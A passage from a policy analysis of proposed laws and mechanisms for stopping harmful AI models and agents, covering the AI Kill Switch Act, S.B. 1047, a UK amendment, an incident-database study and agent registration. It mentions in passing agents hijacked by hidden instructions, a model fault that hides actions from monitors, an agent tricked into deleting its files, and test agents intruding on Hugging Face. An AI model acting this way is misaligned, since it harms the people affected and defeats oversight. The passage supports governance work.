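This last ability matters most for ordinary agents. A model provider that can isolate the wholesaler's account has no reason to cut off anyone else. Most large providers can already do this, and Anthropic did so when it banned the accounts behind the spying campaign. Isolating a "use pattern" could be more useful than isolating an account when harmful requests come from many customers, for example because the same hidden instruction has hijacked all their agents.

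The bill lets either the company or the Secretary identify an account that may be breaking the company's terms of service. The Secretary can compel a suspension only through an emergency order, but a provider whose contract permits suspension at a government's request, as Google Cloud's does, might suspend the account without waiting for one. If the account belonged to a newspaper or an opposition campaign, the Secretary would have silenced it without having to defend an order in court. Limiting the Secretary's role to covered incidents would remove much of this risk.

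#### When a shutdown is the greater danger

TJ Marlin, who runs the security company Guardrail Technologies, supports the law in principle. But he said in Computer Weekly's *US government to consider AI Kill Switch law* that some questions were still open, including who makes the decision, how quickly, and what happens if a mistaken shutdown disables an essential service. The bill answers the first question, since the Secretary decides after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, but the last is harder to answer.

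When Homeland Security writes its rules on shutdown capability, it must consider both the risk to critical infrastructure and milder measures, such as slowing the model, disabling one of its abilities, or moving users to a backup or an earlier version. When the Secretary issues an emergency order, however, the action need only be proportionate to "the nature and immediacy" of the incident. The bill doesn't expressly require the Secretary to consider what else depends on the model, such as a hospital that might use it to schedule operations.

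Marlin also worries that a shutdown button at every major AI company would attract criminals, who might steal it, hold it for ransom, or fake an order. The bill has no procedure for companies to check that an order is genuine. In June Anthropic had 90 minutes to respond to a phone call, and a forger would want to create similar time pressure.

#### Open models

A shutdown order can't stop copies of a model that other people have downloaded. As Marlin put it, the bill "controls providers, not crime". The developer can stop serving its own copy, but a criminal running GLM-5.2 on rented chips could continue.

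Lieu argued in August that the bill should pass this year because advanced closed models, which users can reach only through the developer, were already hacking other companies (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). That is a fair reason for the bill to start with closed models, but it becomes weaker as downloadable models catch up. The only firm that could stop an agent running on a downloadable model might be its host or compute provider, which the bill leaves out.

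#### Evidence, appeals and fines

A company that received an order would have to preserve the model's weights and its telemetry (records of how it had been running). Investigators could then rerun the model and compare its behaviour with the logs. Perez finds no other proposal to stop AI systems that requires this preservation. Under a no-retention contract, however, investigators may have few prompts to examine. The company would also have to notify users of the order as far as practicable and explain how it might affect them.

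The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order would stay in force in the meantime. The Secretary would then have five days to answer, and silence would count as a refusal, so a company that used its full 48 hours might wait a week from the order for a decision. The company would also have 60 days to ask the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. to review the order. The bill does not exempt orders from the ordinary rules on arbitrary decisions, so a judge could probably examine the evidence more closely than under export law.

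Customers could not use this procedure. If the wholesaler lost its model because of another customer's agent, it would have to rely on the provider to petition. The bill doesn't require the Secretary to give the company written reasons. The Secretary must report the basis for the order to Congress, but the bill sets no deadline. The bill also exempts non-public information that companies submit from freedom-of-information laws, so outsiders might never learn whether the alarm was false.

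Defying an order could cost a company up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million a day, in each case after a hearing. A company that ignored an order for 19 days, the time that Fable 5 was offline, could owe $380 million. A "technical defect" that a company fixes within 30 days of discovering it does not count as a violation. That exception makes sense for a late form, but it also gives a company as long as 30 days to fix a broken shutdown switch.

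#### Where the bill stands

At the end of November the bill was still with the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants to pass it in the lame-duck session, before the new Congress meets in January. If it doesn't pass by then, he and Moran will have to reintroduce it. His chances may be better in the new Congress, because House Democrats will hold the majority and elected him to their fourth-highest post on 18 November.

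Bhargava expects some opposition because the controls would be costly to build into existing systems. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, which backs the bill, argues that they would pay for themselves because developers who can stop their agents will be able to sell them for riskier work. Bhargava says some business customers already ask for such controls in their contracts, which slightly supports Beall's argument.

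### Reaching the data centre

California has come closer than Congress to regulating compute providers. In 2024 its legislature passed S.B. 1047, which would have required developers of very large models to be able to carry out a "full shutdown" of training, the model itself, and every modified version under their control. Developers would have had to state in advance when they would carry out a shutdown, taking into account any disruption it might cause to critical infrastructure.

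The bill would also have required operators of large computing clusters to be able to shut down the resources used by any customer with enough processing power to train a covered model. This would have solved part of the open-model problem, because a compute provider can switch off the machines running a downloaded model even though the developer can't recall it. The wholesaler and most agents would have used far less processing power than the threshold.

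Unlike the AI Kill Switch Act, S.B. 1047 would not have let an official order an emergency shutdown. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting that it singled out the largest and most expensive models regardless of whether a system was used in a risky setting. The same objection applies to a federal threshold of $100 million, because a cheap model that controls a chemical plant can be more dangerous than an expensive one that writes invoices.

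Computer Weekly reports that an amendment to Britain's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would let the government turn off data centres and AI models in a dire emergency. Alex Sobel, a Labour member of Parliament, and several other MPs backed it in May 2026. Andrea Miotti of ControlAI, a group that campaigns for stricter controls on AI, also supported it, arguing that Britain could not be sovereign over AI without being able to cut off a dangerous model. The bill was still before Parliament when Computer Weekly described the amendment in July.

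This is the only proposal here that would let a government shut down the data centre where an agent runs. That would also cut off many customers who played no part in causing the emergency, perhaps including a hospital responding to it. Miotti's argument about sovereignty has a practical limit, because many of the models that British firms use run on servers abroad. Shutting down a data centre in Britain would not stop a model running in Virginia, though the government could order British firms not to use it.

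### How aviation restarts what it stops

The AI Kill Switch Act does not state when an order ends or what a company must do to have it lifted. Aviation regulators have a better method, which Perez illustrates with the Boeing 737 MAX.

Two of these aircraft crashed within five months, in Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the model on 13 March 2019, three days after the second crash and before anyone had established the cause. It was the last major regulator to act. China's had acted two days earlier and Europe's one day earlier. The FAA's order took effect immediately, but aircraft already in the air could continue to their "soonest planned landing".

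An order to stop an agent could make a similar allowance, such as letting the invoicing agent finish its current invoice and record what it has sent before it shuts down. This delay would be sensible if the worst outcome is one more false invoice, but reckless if the agent were attacking a hospital.

The FAA set no date for the aircraft's return. In November 2020 it lifted the ban and listed the corrections each aircraft needed before it could fly again. The aircraft's software could push the nose down in response to a faulty sensor reading, so Boeing had to change the software and airlines had to retrain their pilots. Regulators did not require the accident investigators to finish first. They wanted proof that the aircraft was safe, which can be available long before a full account of who was to blame.

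This would suit the invoicing agent well. Its host could require the wholesaler to correct the ledger and then check the next 50 invoices against real orders before restoring full service. A fix is harder to prove for a model such as Fable 5. An airline can confirm that it has installed new software, but no test shows that a model will resist every future jailbreak. A regulator would have to say how much resistance is enough, and the government had published no such standard when it let Fable 5 return.

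The FAA's method also has a drawback, since the grounding lasted 20 months. Regulators sometimes address a risk without stopping the product. When the US road-safety agency recalled about two million Teslas in December 2023 over a driver-assistance feature, the company updated the software and the cars stayed on the road. A provider can often do the same with an agent by removing its access to email while still letting it read the ledger.

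### A blanket halt in court

Judges can review a decision to impose a halt as well as a decision to end one. In 2010, after the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, the US Interior Department banned deepwater drilling for six months. Hornbeck, a company that served the rigs, sued, and a federal judge in Louisiana suspended the ban. He called it a "blanket moratorium, with no parameters" and faulted the department for assuming that every deepwater rig was as dangerous as the one that had failed.

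The FAA also grounded a whole class of aircraft before it knew why two had crashed. But those aircraft all shared one design, and the two crashes happened in similar circumstances. The rigs had different owners, equipment and safety records, so one explosion was weaker evidence about the rest.

An official who wants to stop an AI model should have to say whether the danger extends to every agent that uses it. If a fault in the model makes it hide its actions from monitors, all of those agents may share the fault, and a general halt is easier to defend. If the problem is one wholesaler's corrupt ledger, other customers' agents are no more dangerous than before. The June order fell between these two cases. A flaw in Fable 5's safeguards affected everyone who used it, but the order also covered Mythos 5, which had different safeguards.

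The AI Kill Switch Act would require the company to be able to suspend the accounts involved, so a court could also ask why the Secretary had not ordered the company to do so.

After Hornbeck won, the Interior Department withdrew the ban and issued another to the same effect. The judge held the department in contempt, but an appeals court reversed him in 2013 because his order had covered only the first ban. Some rigs had left the Gulf in the meantime, and two drilling companies later went bankrupt. An AI company that won in court could face the same problem, because nothing in the AI Kill Switch Act would stop the Secretary from immediately issuing a second order.

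## How often providers stop harmful AI systems, and proposals for a rule

The laws on stopping AI rarely mention hosts or compute providers. That would matter less if those firms already stopped most harmful systems on their own. Perez tried to measure how often anyone stops a harmful system, and uses the results to argue for an emergency power that would apply directly to infrastructure firms.

### What stopped 241 systems

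The study uses the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses involving AI. Perez had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classify 1,400 incidents using the same written rules. Perez excluded 187 incidents in which AI was incidental to the harm, leaving 1,213.

In 972 of these, about 80%, nothing stopped the system. Withdrawing a system after the harm was complete did not count as a stop. In 2016, for example, a security robot in a Silicon Valley shopping mall ran into a small child and then resumed its patrol. The mall took its robots out of service within days, but Perez did not count that as a stop.

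Something did stop the system in the other 241 incidents.

| What stopped the system | Incidents | Share of stops |
|---|---|---|
| A private decision, such as a developer withdrawing its product | 76 | 32% |
| An order from an official body | 58 | 24% |
| A court order | 41 | 17% |
| A cut-off by a platform or cloud provider | 34 | 14% |
| A technical stop built into the system | 32 | 13% |

In a typical private decision, Microsoft took its chatbot Tay offline within a day in 2016 because it was posting racist messages. Platforms and cloud providers stopped the system in fewer than 3% of the incidents. Only 13 of the 41 court orders came from private claims such as contract and tort, the kind a defrauded shop would bring.

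### Missing authority and missing technology

Perez also asked whether somebody could have stopped the other 972 systems. In 340 cases, a stop was available but nobody used it. In the remaining 632, a stop was possible in principle. For 506 of these (80%), the technology allowed a stop but the legal authority to carry it out or require it was missing, and for the other 126 the technology was missing.

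COMPAS is a program that scores how likely a defendant is to reoffend. American courts kept using it for years after critics had documented its errors and racial skew. Switching it off would have been technically easy, but no institution had the job of reviewing or suspending it.

The pattern reverses for agentic systems. Technical capacity was missing in 30 of 35 such cases, and legal authority in only five. However, Perez's category includes physical machines, and 15 of the 30 cases involved vehicles and eight involved robots. A self-driving car that fails to recognise a lorry needs better sensors or software, which a host cannot supply by closing an account. Only six cases involved software agents, too few to say much about a program like the wholesaler's invoicing agent, which its host can shut down at any time. Perez had not planned this breakdown and calls it exploratory.

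Agentic systems were also stopped more often, in 32% of incidents, compared with 18% for systems with no autonomy. Perez can't tell whether this is because institutions are more wary of autonomous systems or because those systems are more dangerous.

### How far to trust the coding

The two models agreed on whether AI was central to the harm in 91% of incidents, on what stopped the system in 80%, and on whether a stop had been feasible in 60%. Two coders would often agree by chance, because most incidents had no stop. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this and runs from 0 for chance agreement to 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.47, 0.46 and 0.32 for the three questions. The finding that most systems kept running is therefore better supported than the findings about what was missing. There is no agreement figure for the split between legal and technical gaps.

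The models could also be wrong when they agreed. Perez rechecked 24 of the harder cases on which they had agreed and changed the result in five. The default rule for cases that stayed in dispute, however, went against Perez's argument. Deciding those cases the other way would raise the share of cases with no stop from 80% to about 86%.

The figure of 506 depends heavily on one rule. Perez had the models classify deepfakes and other AI-generated content spread through platforms as legal gaps, because the law imposed no duty to remove them and offered no remedy that worked across borders. Claude cited this rule in 331 of the 506 cases. Perez tested the effect of reversing the 78 cases in which the rule had settled a disagreement, and the legal share fell from 80% to between 68% and 77%. This test left most of the rule's influence unexamined. A critic could argue that the gap is technical, since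 nobody can reliably screen such content before it appears. On the extreme assumption that all 331 cases are technical gaps, only 28% of the 632 would still be legal gaps.

The database also contains only what people reported. If a host pauses an agent before it hurts anyone, there is usually nothing to report, so the true share of dangerous systems that somebody stops is probably higher than 20%. The database includes some near misses but doesn't label them, so Perez could not correct for this. Public harms such as deepfakes are also more likely to be reported than a few wrong invoices.

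### What the numbers leave out about providers

The 34 cut-offs are weak evidence of how often providers suspend customers, because a ban may not lead to a public incident. Anthropic alone banned at least 832 accounts for malicious cyber activity in the year to March 2026. The study also does not report how long each stop took, so it can't show whether providers act faster than officials or courts.

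"Missing legal authority" is also easy to misread. Perez gives the example of an operator that could shut down its own system but has no legal duty to. One coder might call that stop available, while another might call it absent because nobody could require it. The models' codings differed on this boundary in 273 of the 972 cases. In one incident, an infrastructure firm cut off a system, but Perez still recorded a legal gap because no law could have compelled the firm to act.

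A host with a contract like AWS's might therefore have had the right to suspend the customer in an incident that Perez lists as lacking authority. The 506 cases are some evidence that the law should require suspension more often, but they don't show that providers need more permission to suspend.

The database also omits most wrongful suspensions, because it collects harms that AI systems cause. When a business loses a harmless agent for a week, the provider's decision caused the harm. Researchers who study these incidents can find cases where a provider stopped a system too late or never stopped it, but they will seldom find a wrongful suspension.

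### Forty instruments, seven with binding rules

Perez then surveyed forty instruments on AI, including statutes, international agreements, technical standards and companies' own policies. Seven contain a binding requirement about stopping an AI system: the EU's AI Act, California's law on labelling AI-made content, two sets of Chinese rules, two Korean laws and Vietnam's law. Only three of these provide for stopping a system that is already running.

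The count slightly overstates the gap because it treats 13 American state laws on companion chatbots as separate instruments. Grouping them would give seven out of 28. Still, none of the 13 requires a company to end a conversation, even when a user expresses suicidal thoughts and must be referred to crisis services. The safety frameworks of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI also have no procedure for stopping a model already in use, though they provide for delaying or withholding one.

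No instrument in force that was written for AI targets what Perez calls the infrastructure layer, meaning the servers, processors and power supply that agents depend on. The EU's Digital Services Act binds hosts, and American export controls reach data centres, but neither was designed to halt a running agent. Perez also left out measures against a single user, such as China's rule on suspending people who repeatedly enter unlawful material. Suspending one customer is the most common action a provider takes, so the survey is a better guide to what officials can order than to what providers do.

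### Perez's order to infrastructure firms

Perez proposes that the agency overseeing an AI system could order infrastructure firms to interrupt a particular activity by an agent when necessary to prevent serious and imminent harm. The order could go to compute providers, firms that host models, and operators of the gateways that carry an agent's requests to its tools.

The agency would have to identify the activity, limit the disruption to other users and state its reasons. The order would expire after a short period unless the agency showed again that it was still needed. In the order, the agency would also set the conditions for resuming the activity and specify who could certify that they had been met. Anyone affected would get a prompt review.

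The June order against Anthropic, which was barely explained and covered every foreign national, would have failed several of these conditions. Perez would let the agency act before harm happens, while the AI Kill Switch Act applies to large AI companies and only after a defined incident.

Perez would require the firms behind an agent to keep the ability to stop it and to agree on a joint plan for stopping it before it starts work. This is reasonable for an agent that runs a water plant. But for a wholesaler that pays its host $300 a month, negotiating a plan with the host, the model provider and the email firm could cost more than the service, so small customers would need a standard plan.

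Firms would also have to check that an order is genuine. Perez cites an agent that deleted its own files and handed over its administrative privileges because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's. The check therefore has to happen outside the agent, in a program it can't alter.

Perez leaves some of the hardest details open, including what counts as serious harm, how long a "short" period is and how quickly a "prompt" review must come. These details could determine whether the safeguards are effective. The American Clean Air Act, one of Perez's comparisons, lets the environmental regulator issue an emergency order for up to 60 days. Many small businesses would not survive a suspension that long if it stopped them from sending invoices.

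### Registration as an off-switch

An official could also stop an agent by making it unlawful to do business with the agent. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) proposes that governments register agents, much as they register companies, so that people know whom to sue. Anyone doing business with an agent would have to check its registration, as employers in many countries must check that a new employee is allowed to work. If an agent broke the law, the government could revoke its registration, and the agent would quickly lose its economic value.

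Hadfield proposes revocation for agents and a quicker suspension for the most advanced models. A suspension could take effect almost at once if a buyer's software checked a model's registration every time it called the model. Suspending an agent would harm the wholesaler less than revocation, since the agent could resume work once someone had repaired its ledger. But Perez notes that Hadfield's suspension has no time limit, so a cautious official could leave it in place indefinitely.

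A clear advantage of registration over an order to a host is that it can work when the host is abroad or unknown. But the agent keeps running. That is tolerable if the agent needs other people's cooperation, as one that sells goods does. It doesn't help against intruders such as OpenAI's test agents, which did not need Hugging Face's cooperation. Registration is also less precise than Perez's order, which could be limited to one activity. Under registration, the wholesaler's customers would have to refuse the agent's true invoices along with the false ones.

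According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), a US Senate bill, S. 5051, would have the Federal Trade Commission register companies that provide consumer agents and would require large platforms to let registered agents work on their services. This would weaken Amazon's power to shut out agents like Perplexity's. But if the Commission removed a company's registration as a punishment after one agent went wrong, all of its customers' agents could lose access.

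*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more precise control. It would tie each registered agent to a legally responsible person and set out the agent's authority in terms that software checks as the agent acts. Withdrawing that authority would be a "legal kill switch". In principle, such a check could block a demand for payment that matches no order and still let a valid invoice through. It would need an accurate record of orders, which a wholesaler with a corrupt ledger does not have.

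### Private discretion, or a judge first

Drawing on a workshop in August, Hadfield, Hendrycks and Wu (2026) describe a registry that industry could start without new legislation. Each agent would have an identifier that does not name the responsible person, but others could ask the registry who that person is. For more privacy, a neutral third party could hold the sensitive details and disclose them only through due process of law if the agent had caused harm. Businesses could choose whether to check the identifier.

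Leaving the check optional protects customers from an official who might abuse the power to delist agents. It also makes delisting much less effective at stopping an agent, because a business that profits from dealing with a bad agent can skip the check. The three writers would be stricter about money, and suggest norms and procedures for freezing accounts known to belong to rogue agents. They also warn that overly tight limits may push agents to cryptocurrency, where payments are harder to reverse.

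Legislators could instead leave the decision to private firms and hold them liable if they act too late. A lawsuit that California filed on 16 November 2026 may show how well liability works for AI developers. According to Blycha and colleagues, the state alleges that OpenAI endangered the public by developing and testing powerful models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, and it cites the Hugging Face intrusion. The threat of such a lawsuit may encourage firms to watch their agents more closely, but any judgment will come long after the agents have stopped.

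American workplace-safety law, by contrast, requires a judge's approval before the government can close a dangerous workplace. An inspector who finds an imminent danger can only warn the people there and recommend that the Secretary of Labor ask a federal court for an order. This protects employers from an overzealous inspector, but under a similar rule for AI agents, an agent could send thousands of messages while lawyers drafted the request. The Clean Air Act is a better model for agents because it lets the regulator go to court when there is time and issue its own order when a lawsuit is impracticable. Perez's proposal would let the agency act first even if a judge were available the same day.

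### Testing the order on the invoicing agent

Perez's order probably could not be used against the wholesaler's agent. The harm is imminent, since the next false demand may go out within a minute, but a few hundred false invoices are unlikely to count as "serious" harm if that word is to limit the power at all. The host and the email firm would still have to decide under their contracts whether to suspend the agent.

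The order becomes useful if the problem spreads. For example, the same hidden instruction might hijack invoicing agents at 3,000 businesses and make them send false payment demands to hospitals and town councils. No single host could see the whole attack, but an agency that had collected the complaints could order the email firms to hold payment demands from those agents for three days. The order would not block the agents' other messages or shut down the businesses' servers. A business could resume sending payment demands once it had removed the instruction and an accountant had matched a sample of its invoices to real orders.

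#### Would it prevent a late stop?

If each agent sends one false demand a minute, more than a million would go out during a six-hour delay. Six hours would be quick for the agency to notice the pattern, identify the agents and contact the right firms. Providers would still have to stop the first wave by suspending agents under their own contracts. The order would help most afterwards, when some firms had acted and others were waiting because they did not want to lose a customer.

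It would have done little about the Hugging Face intrusion. Until 20 July nobody knew that the agents were OpenAI's, so an agency would not have known whom to order. By the time it could have found out, OpenAI was already shutting them down.

Perez also proposes that, for certain actions, the law could require a delay between an agent's instruction and its irreversible effect, for example by holding a transfer before it settles. This might do more for people who receive false invoices. A hospital that paid a false invoice on Monday could cancel the payment on Tuesday, after finding that it had ordered nothing. Honest suppliers would wait a day longer for their money, so Perez would limit such delays to actions whose potential harm justifies them.

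#### Would it prevent a wrongful one?

If the agency misidentified 5% of the 3,000 agents, 150 innocent businesses would be unable to send invoices. They could use the stated reasons to dispute the order, which would expire after three days unless the agency renewed it. But the review would come after the stop, so it could shorten a wrongful stop but not prevent one. Perez says the law should assign liability for wrongful stops, but the proposed order includes no compensation for these businesses.

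The safeguards would also bind only the agency. A host that suspended the same businesses under its own contract would not have to set an expiry date or offer a prompt review, and outside the EU it might not have to give reasons. The safeguards would therefore not have affected Google's mistaken ban on Noah in November.

That difference would let officials get around the rule. An official who lacked evidence of serious harm could instead ask a provider to suspend the agent, if the provider's contract permits suspension at a government's request. Congress could prevent this by requiring any official request to suspend an agent to meet the same conditions as an order.
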